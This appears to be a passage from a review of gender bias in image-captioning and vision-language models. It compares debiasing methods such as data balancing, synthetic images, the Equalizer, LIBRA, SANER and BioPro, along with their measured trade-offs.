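VentureBeat's news report *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API* cites a University of Colorado study of services from Amazon, Microsoft and others. The services correctly identified the gender of more than 95% of cisgender men and women (people whose gender matches the one assigned to them at birth), but misidentified trans men as women 38% of the time. They misidentified every person with no gender identity because they could return only "male" or "female".

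Removing gender words did not prevent stereotyped role labels. *Gender bias in image labeling systems* (Lockhart, 2020) discusses a study of congressional portraits that Lockhart wrote with Schwemmer and others. In that study, Google's job labels were all gender-neutral, but the service still labelled men "military officer" and "hotel manager" much more often than women.

Captions from Microsoft's Image Analysis service contain "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" by default, but customers can choose a setting that replaces these words with "person". The documentation's example, "a man pointing at a screen", would become "a person pointing at a screen". The setting also removes information about age, since "a boy" becomes "a person" too. The documentation doesn't mention job titles, so a word like "manager" would presumably stay. Microsoft's *Overview* of alt-text generation acknowledges that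 captions occasionally call a man "woman" or an adult woman "girl", and suggests using gender-neutral captions to avoid some of these errors.

The setting will disappear when Microsoft retires the service on 25 September 2028. The company directs customers to alternatives, including OpenAI's GPT models. Customers who switch to a general model will probably have to write their own gender rule into the prompt.

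### Do instructions change what people write?

There is some indirect evidence that what annotators are told affects what they write. Japanese annotators, for example, used words like "foreign" until researchers told them to stop. Gurari and colleagues' workers, who knew that the captions were for blind people, wrote an average of 13.0 words and 1.4 adjectives per caption, compared with 11.3 and 0.9 in COCO. Gurari and colleagues suggest that knowing the audience may have encouraged more detail, but the pictures were also different and may have shown more complex scenes.

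The Flickr30K captions show that a general ban on assumptions is not enough. A specific rule with examples of people might work better, as it apparently did for "foreign". None of these studies tested such a rule for gender or rank by giving the same pictures to one group of annotators with the rule and another without it.

When models write the captions, prompts serve as the instructions, and their wording matters, as Copilot's response to "the man or woman" in the fashion study showed. Prompts could also discourage or encourage unwarranted inferences. Girrbach and colleagues' request for objective descriptions may have kept crime words out of their generated captions. The request for "vivid" captions in *Xray-Visual Models* could encourage invented details, especially if the model rewrites the text without seeing the video.

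## Which interventions reduce the bias, and what do they cost?

Better annotation rules don't fix existing captions or models, but developers can change the training data, the model or the text it produces. Most methods researchers have tried reduce one kind of gender bias, but several make another kind worse or remove correct gender words.

### Why balancing men and women isn't enough

The simplest change is to train on equal numbers of images of men and women. Burns and colleagues did this by drawing COCO images of women more often during training. The captioning model's gender error rate stayed at about 12.8%, and the model still described 34% of the women as men. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women, the error rate fell only from 19.3% to 18.3%.

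Balancing the total number of images of men and women doesn't change which objects each group appears with. About 90% of COCO's surfboard images show only men, according to Tang and colleagues. If a developer counted every image of a woman three times, the female share of the surfboard images would rise from 10% to 25%, so a surfboard would still indicate that the person is probably a man.

A developer could instead balance each object separately, so that for every object *a* and gender *g*

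p(a | g) = p(a)

Developers can balance a dataset so that each object is equally common in images of women and images of men. Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, explain why this can fail. Combinations of objects can still reveal gender. Suppose half the women in a dataset have both a dog and a pizza and the other half have neither, while half the men have only a dog and half have only a pizza. Each object is equally common for both genders, but the combination identifies the gender every time. Developers also can't balance what nobody has labelled, such as an image's colours or a person's distance from an object.

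### Training on synthetic images

To avoid these problems, Hirota and colleagues made training images in which men and women have the same surroundings. They erased the main person from each COCO photograph and had an image generator fill the gap, making 30 versions with a woman and 30 with a man. Because image generators also produce stereotyped images, software then picked the best version for each gender, based on how well it matched the caption, whether it contained the same objects as the original, and whether the colours were similar.

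The researchers trained three captioning models on the results and tested them on real photographs. They measured LIC, which compares how much a model's captions and human captions reveal about gender after the gender words are removed. They also covered the people in the test images and counted the words the models wrote for each gender. The ratio in the table is the larger count divided by the smaller, so 1 is ideal. METEOR measures similarity to human captions, and higher is better.

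| Training data | ClipCap: ratio | LIC | METEOR | BLIP-2: ratio | LIC | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 2.5 | 2.2 | 29.1 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 29.5 |
| Some photographs repeated to balance objects | 3.2 | 3.5 | 28.6 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 28.7 |
| Some photographs removed to balance objects | 1.4 | 4.1 | 28.0 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 28.3 |
| Photographs plus synthetic images | 2.5 | 1.7 | 29.0 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 29.4 |
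| Synthetic images only | 1.3 | 0.3 | 28.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 29.3 |

Synthetic images alone gave the best ratio and the lowest LIC for both models, but slightly lowered their METEOR scores. The third model's METEOR score fell more, from 26.9 to 25.7. Removing photographs greatly improved the ratio but raised ClipCap's LIC, perhaps because the model had less varied training data.

Adding synthetic images to real ones worked less well because it created a new clue to gender. The researchers added a synthetic image only for the gender that the original photograph didn't show. COCO has more men, so most of the synthetic people were women, and the models could learn to associate traces of image generation with women. To test this, the researchers regenerated a random body part, such as a hand, in each test photograph. When ClipCap was trained on both real and synthetic images, its ratio of captions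 with male words to captions with female words fell from about 2.5 on the original photographs to 0.8 on the altered ones. When it was trained on synthetic images alone, the ratio fell only slightly, from 1.7 to 1.6.

The results have two weaknesses. A model can have a ratio near 1 and still guess the gender of people it can't see, as long as it guesses "man" and "woman" about equally often. The surroundings also changed somewhat, and even among the images that passed all three checks, crowdworkers judged the objects near the person similar to the originals in only 57% of cases and their colours in 46%.

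### Balancing the data for CLIP

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, tested balancing on a much larger scale. They trained over 150 contrastive models, most of them on a billion image-text pairs from the web, and distinguished two kinds of bias. Representation bias is a general lean towards one gender:

max over genders of |target share − actual share|

If the target is 50% women and 50% men but 80% of the images show men, the representation bias is 0.3. Association bias is a link between gender and something else, such as an occupation:

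max over occupations of |P(occupation | woman) − P(occupation | man)|

If 6% of the images of women and 1% of the images of men are labelled "nurse", the difference for that occupation is 0.05.

Their algorithm weights each pair so that the genders are balanced and gender is unrelated to any occupation on a list. It then samples pairs according to their weights, which removes about 10% of the data. A second version also makes gender unrelated to words such as "computer" and "briefcase". Otherwise, a model might still link pilots with men because cockpits look like machines, and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data.

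Balancing reduced both kinds of bias in the models. Including the extra words reduced representation bias further but weakened the effect on association bias, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once. Representation bias depended mostly on the last data a model saw, even if that was only the final tenth of training, so a short period of extra training on balanced data can correct it. Association bias depended on how much of the total training used balanced data, which makes it harder to fix in a finished model.

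The models became better at classifying images but worse at matching them with captions. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues traced this to the removal of image-caption pairs that show people. Few images in standard classification tests show people, but over 40% of COCO's do.

This drawback disappeared when the researchers used SigLIP, a newer contrastive method, and filtered out poorly matched image-text pairs. They showed the model a man and a woman and had it choose which one had a given occupation. For the most biased occupation, on one set of faces, the gap between the genders fell from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points, which means the model favoured one gender about 65% of the time instead of about 69%. Accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly, from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the model also got better at matching COCO images to captions. Balancing therefore does not necessarily worsen performance, but most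 of the association remained, and the researchers recommend combining balancing with other methods.

### Changing the words in the captions

Developers can also edit the captions instead of the images. Bhargava and Forsyth, for example, replaced the gender words in COCO's captions with neutral ones to train a model that doesn't mention gender. This removes correct gender words along with annotators' guesses about gender, but keeps other stereotyped details, such as clothes and job titles.

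Software can easily swap gendered words in a caption, turning "a woman is eating salad" into "a man is eating salad". If the picture clearly shows a woman, the new caption is false and should not be used as an example of correct output. LIBRA and SANER, both described below, use swapped captions in other ways.

### Equalizer: unsure or confident

Burns and colleagues designed the Equalizer to make a captioning model rely on the person rather than the surroundings. It adds two penalties to the usual penalty for predicting the wrong next word.

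The first applies to a copy of the image in which the person has been painted over in a uniform colour. Where the annotator wrote a gender word, the penalty is

|p("woman") − p("man")|

which is zero if the model considers the two words equally likely. A kitchen or a snowboard should then no longer affect the choice.

The second penalty applies to the original image. If the annotator wrote "woman", it is

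p("man") / (p("woman") + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the model gives "woman" a probability of 0.5, "man" 0.2 and "person" 0.3, the penalty is about 0.4. It depends only on the balance between "woman" and "man", so the model can still choose "person".

| Training | Gender error, usual test set | Gender error, balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.8% | 19.3% |
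| First penalty only | 12.4% | 17.4% |
| Second penalty only | 7.6% | 10.1% |
| Both | 7.0% | 8.1% |

The second penalty accounted for most of the reduction in bias, although using both penalties worked best. Part of the improvement came from the model using more neutral words, especially for men. METEOR fell from 25.2 to 24.3, perhaps because the model wrote "person" where annotators had written "man" or "woman".

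The method also relies on the annotators, because the second penalty applies whenever an annotator used a gender word, even as a guess. If the annotator called a distant surfer "a man", the Equalizer trains the model to be confident that the surfer is a man.

A more serious drawback is that the rest of the caption can become more stereotyped. *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023) reports that the Equalizer reduced one model's gender error rate from 14.6% to 7.8% but raised its LIC, a measure of this stereotyping, from 1.4 to 6.8. In one example, the original model captioned an image of a woman "a man and a baby elephant standing in the water". With the Equalizer, the caption became "a woman in a bikini standing next to a dog", which corrected the gender but got the animal wrong.

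### LIBRA: restoring biased captions

Hirota and colleagues developed LIBRA to reduce both problems. It is a separate model that rewrites another model's captions, and it learns to do so from captions that the researchers deliberately made more stereotyped:

1. A classifier tries to guess the person's gender from a human caption whose gender word is hidden. If it guesses wrong, the scene is unusual for that gender, so software swaps the gender word to fit the stereotype. A woman wearing a tie becomes a man wearing a tie.
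2. A language model replaces about 15% of the words in a caption. Software keeps the new version only if it makes the person's gender easier to guess, for example by adding a kitchen to a caption about a woman.
3. LIBRA receives the biased caption, with some words hidden, and the image. It learns to reproduce the original human caption.

LIBRA reduced LIC in all nine captioning models tested and gender errors in seven. The error rate fell most for the weakest model, NIC, from 23.6% to 5.7%. For OSCAR, which was already accurate, the error rate rose from 3.0% to 4.6%, although its LIC fell from 2.4 to 0.3. Some of the benefit came simply from rewriting the captions. In another model, a version of LIBRA that learned to repair random changes instead of biased ones reduced LIC from 4.7 to 2.2, while LIBRA itself reduced it to 1.5.

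Scores for similarity to human captions often fell, but a lower score doesn't always mean a worse caption. In one caption of a man in front of a truck, LIBRA changed "standing" to "posing". Both words fit the picture, but BLEU-4, which counts shared phrases, dropped from 79.6 to 47.5. COCO's annotators use "posing" more often for women, so LIBRA lost points for departing from their habit.

LIBRA's main weakness is that it treats human captions as correct. If annotators guessed the gender of someone who was barely visible, LIBRA may learn to guess too, and two later tests suggest that it does. When Hirota and colleagues covered the people in test images, LIBRA raised the ratio of the more common gender's words to the other's in ClipCap's captions from 2.5 to 6.5. *BioPro*, described below, found that LIBRA also added gender words to captions of people whose gender was unclear.

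### SANER: neutral text in CLIP

CLIP needs a different approach because it doesn't write captions. Its bias can lie in the embeddings of neutral phrases. For example, "a photo of a doctor" may be closer to "a male doctor" than to "a female doctor". An older method, projection, removes the directions associated with gender from text embeddings, even when the user has asked for a woman, as in "a female doctor".

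*SANER* (Hirota, Chen and colleagues, 2024) changes CLIP's embeddings only for phrases that don't specify gender. It turns a caption such as "a woman is eating salad" into a neutral version with "person", a female version and a male version. A small network added to CLIP learns to adjust the neutral version's embedding so that it is equally similar to the other two. One training penalty is the standard deviation of the two similarities, so similarities of 0.90 and 0.94 give a penalty of 0.02, and equal ones give zero. Other penalties limit how much the original captions' embeddings change. The method needs only lists of gender words, not gender labels for images.

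In searches for people in various occupations, SANER reduced the average MaxSkew from 0.337 to 0.145. This roughly corresponds to a drop from 70% to 58% in the share of the top thousand faces that show the same gender. Projection raised the average MaxSkew to 0.374. SANER hardly affected general performance, with ImageNet accuracy falling from 65.4% to 65.2%.

The researchers also used the modified text component in the image generator Stable Diffusion. For prompts that named an occupation but no gender, the measure of imbalance fell from 0.51 to 0.39, which means the more common gender's share fell from about 86% to 78%. When a prompt asked for a woman, Stable Diffusion always produced one with SANER, but only 58% of the time with projection. SANER therefore avoids projection's worst side effect, although the pictures remain far from balanced.

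### BioPro: neutral only when gender is unclear

*BioPro* applies the same idea to captions. The aim is to remove gender words when nobody can tell the person's gender and keep them when it is clear. The method needs no retraining, because it changes the model's internal numbers while the model is running:

1. Run 5,000 pairs of generated pictures through the model. The two pictures in a pair are alike except that one shows a man and the other a woman.
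2. Subtract one picture's numbers from the other's. Most of what remains represents gender.
3. Find the few directions, U, that account for most of these differences.
4. For a new picture with numbers h, calculate h′ = (I − UUᵀ)h, which removes the part of h that lies along those directions.
5. Use h′ only if that part is small. A large value suggests that the person's gender is clear, so the model keeps the original h.

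For example, suppose the first number in a list represents gender. A picture with the numbers (0.3, 0.8, 0.5) would become (0, 0.8, 0.5), while one with (2.1, 0.8, 0.5) would stay the same. The developers set the cut-off using COCO images whose gender labels are either clear or "unsure".

They tested the method on the other half of these images, about 1,700 where the person's gender was unclear and 5,400 where it was clear. They compared it with LIBRA and with two prompts that told the model not to assign a gender when the picture left it unclear. The table shows the percentage of captions with a gender word.

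| Method | LLaVA-1.5: unclear | LLaVA-1.5: clear | LLaVA-NeXT: unclear | LLaVA-NeXT: clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 80% | 16% | 73% |
| First prompt | 22% | 62% | 8% | 49% |
| Second prompt | 16% | 55% | 7% | 39% |
| LIBRA | 64% | 90% | 69% | 93% |
| BioPro | 23% | 69% | 12% | 64% |
| BioPro applied to every image | 20% | 62% | 11% | 56% |

When a person's gender was unclear from the image, the prompts removed more gender words from the captions than BioPro did, but they also removed more when the gender was clear. LIBRA made the models much more likely to mention gender in both cases. It also raised their METEOR scores, which fits the explanation that LIBRA imitates annotators, including when they guess a person's gender.

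To combine the two goals, the study uses

√(U² + (C − C₀)²)

where U is the percentage for unclear images, C is the percentage for clear images, and C₀ is the unmodified model's percentage for clear images. Lower is better. BioPro had the best score on both models, but on LLaVA-NeXT it was only slightly better than doing nothing, at 14.9 against 15.9.

The percentages also don't show how many captions lost a gender word. With BioPro, LLaVA-NeXT used gender words in about 60 fewer captions for images where the person's gender was unclear, and in about 460 fewer for images where it was clear. The method is therefore less selective than its description suggests. The scores don't measure whether the remaining gender words were right. Both models had about 7 billion parameters and are now old, so a newer model might follow the prompts better.

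Image generators need an extra step because a picture of a person usually has to suggest a gender. In the generator FLUX.1-dev, removing the gender directions only lowered the more common gender's average share across ten occupations from 93% to 92%. Also adding a step that pushes some prompts towards the less common gender lowered the share to 68%. When a prompt specified a gender, the generator still followed it in 99.8% of cases.

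### Comparing the methods

The studies used different models and tests, so the numbers in this table show each method's effect within its own study and can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | What changes | Retraining? | What improves | What worsens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing photographs to balance objects | Training images | Yes | Ratio with people covered: 2.5 to 1.4 | LIC: 2.2 to 4.1 |
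| Synthetic images only | Training images | Yes | The same ratio: 2.5 to 1.3; LIC: 2.2 to 0.3 | METEOR: 29.1 to 28.5 |
| Balancing CLIP's data | Choice of image-text pairs | Yes, at least in part | Representation and association bias | Matching of images and captions, except with SigLIP and filtered data |
| Equalizer | Training penalties | Yes | Gender error: 12.8% to 7.0% | METEOR: 25.2 to 24.3; LIC in a later test |
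| LIBRA | Finished captions | Only a separate rewriting model | LIC for all nine models | Gender words for unclear images: 36% to 64% |
| SANER | CLIP's text embeddings | Only a small added network | MaxSkew for occupations: 0.337 to 0.145 | ImageNet accuracy: 65.4% to 65.2% |
| Prompting | The request | No | Gender words for unclear images: 36% to 16–22% | Gender words for clear images: 80% to 55–62% |
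| BioPro | Internal numbers | No | Gender words for unclear images: 36% to 23% | Gender words for clear images: 80% to 69% |

### Is it fair to be neutral everywhere?

Always writing "person" avoids misgendering and is easy to implement, since software can replace gendered words after the caption is finished. But it also removes correct gender words, which some of the people Bennett and colleagues interviewed wanted captions to include.

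*BioPro* argues that treating everyone identically is not always fair. Projection's failure with "a female doctor" supports this, because the prompt explicitly asked for a woman and the incorrect pictures showed men.

*ViD* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) aims for the correct gender rather than neutrality. The method changes which parts of the input a model can draw on, so that the picture influences the answer more than habits of language do. On COCO, LLaVA's score rose from 0.67 to 0.998, where 1 is best. However, the score leaves out captions without a gender word, so a model could do well by naming gender only in the easiest pictures.

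As with annotation rules, the disagreement is mostly about people whose gender seems clear, and the best choice depends on the use. Gender words are more necessary in a search engine than in a tool that labels strangers' photographs. But even a "clear" label records what observers thought, so a selective method can, with high confidence, misgender someone whom most observers would misgender.

### Do the fixes carry over to other tasks?

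A method can work well on the data its developers used and do little elsewhere. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) reports that its method reduced age skew from 0.421 to 0.151 on one collection of faces, but only from 0.657 to 0.641 on another and from 0.744 to 0.742 on FACET, a set of more varied photographs. An older method made the skew worse on both sets of faces but gave the best result on FACET, at 0.635.

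Debiasing can also damage abilities that have nothing to do with gender. *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (2023) found that removing part of CLIP's embeddings to reduce gender bias made the model worse at several unrelated tasks. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) also reports large losses from earlier methods, but a loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy from its own. In the *ViD* tests, one rival method reduced a model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about objects from 82% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Some of these extreme drops came from answers in the wrong format, so they don't always mean a model had stopped recognizing objects.

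It is also unclear how much a less biased CLIP would reduce bias in the models that developers build with it. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) used 29 versions of CLIP to train captioning and question-answering models, and measured bias before and after. None of the many combinations of bias measures, tasks and groups they compared showed a consistently strong link between CLIP's bias and that of the resulting models. The likely reason is that the versions of CLIP became more alike when the researchers adapted them to work with the same kind of language model.

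This suggests developers can't assume that reducing bias in CLIP will reduce it in a chatbot that uses CLIP. But Ramos and colleagues compared ordinary versions of CLIP, not versions with and without debiasing. Their result also doesn't apply to systems that use CLIP's embeddings directly. For example, SANER affected Stable Diffusion because the generator received the modified text embeddings.

Even within one task, a model with low average bias can be highly biased on some kinds of pictures. The version of CLIP with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest bias on pictures of people with guitars.

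### Does a neutral caption hide an unchanged model?

Prompting for neutral wording and using software to edit finished captions both leave the model unchanged, so its associations can reappear when the user asks a different question. Marin-Llobet and colleagues showed that models which rarely mention gender in descriptions will answer "male" when forced to guess, and that the models' internal associations can differ from both their descriptions and their guesses.

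This matters more to a developer who uses the same embeddings for search or trains another model on them than to someone who only reads the captions.

Removing gender information from a model's internal numbers may remove other information too. Hirota and colleagues tested a method that trains an object-recognition model until a second model can no longer recover gender from those numbers. The method reduced how much the model's predictions revealed about gender, beyond what the correct labels reveal, from 13.4 to 3.3. It also lowered the model's accuracy score from 66.4 to 63.3, and the researchers suspect that the model had lost information about objects. Training on synthetic images reduced the gender measure less, to 7.5, but left accuracy at 66.0.

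*BioPro* removes only a few linear directions and acknowledges that gender may be mixed with other information in more complicated ways. SANER leaves CLIP's image embeddings unchanged, so they keep whatever associations they had. Neither method's main tests check whether a new classifier could still recover gender after the change. Such a test would show how much gender information remained, though some should remain because the model needs it to correctly describe pictures of clearly visible men and women.

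### Does any method target authority?

None of these methods targets authority or status. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues come closest in their introduction, which shows images of male managers talking to female secretaries, made by Google's image generator Imagen. But their experiments balance gender across occupations and don't test who outranks whom.

Replacing the gender words in the whiteboard caption would leave the words "manager" and "assistant" unchanged. The Equalizer's penalties apply only to the words "man" and "woman". LIBRA learns to reproduce what annotators wrote, so if they had guessed that someone was a manager, "manager" would count as correct. SANER could make "a photo of a manager" equally close to pictures of men and women, which might weaken the link between gender and rank in a search. It would not stop a captioning model from describing one of the two people as in charge.
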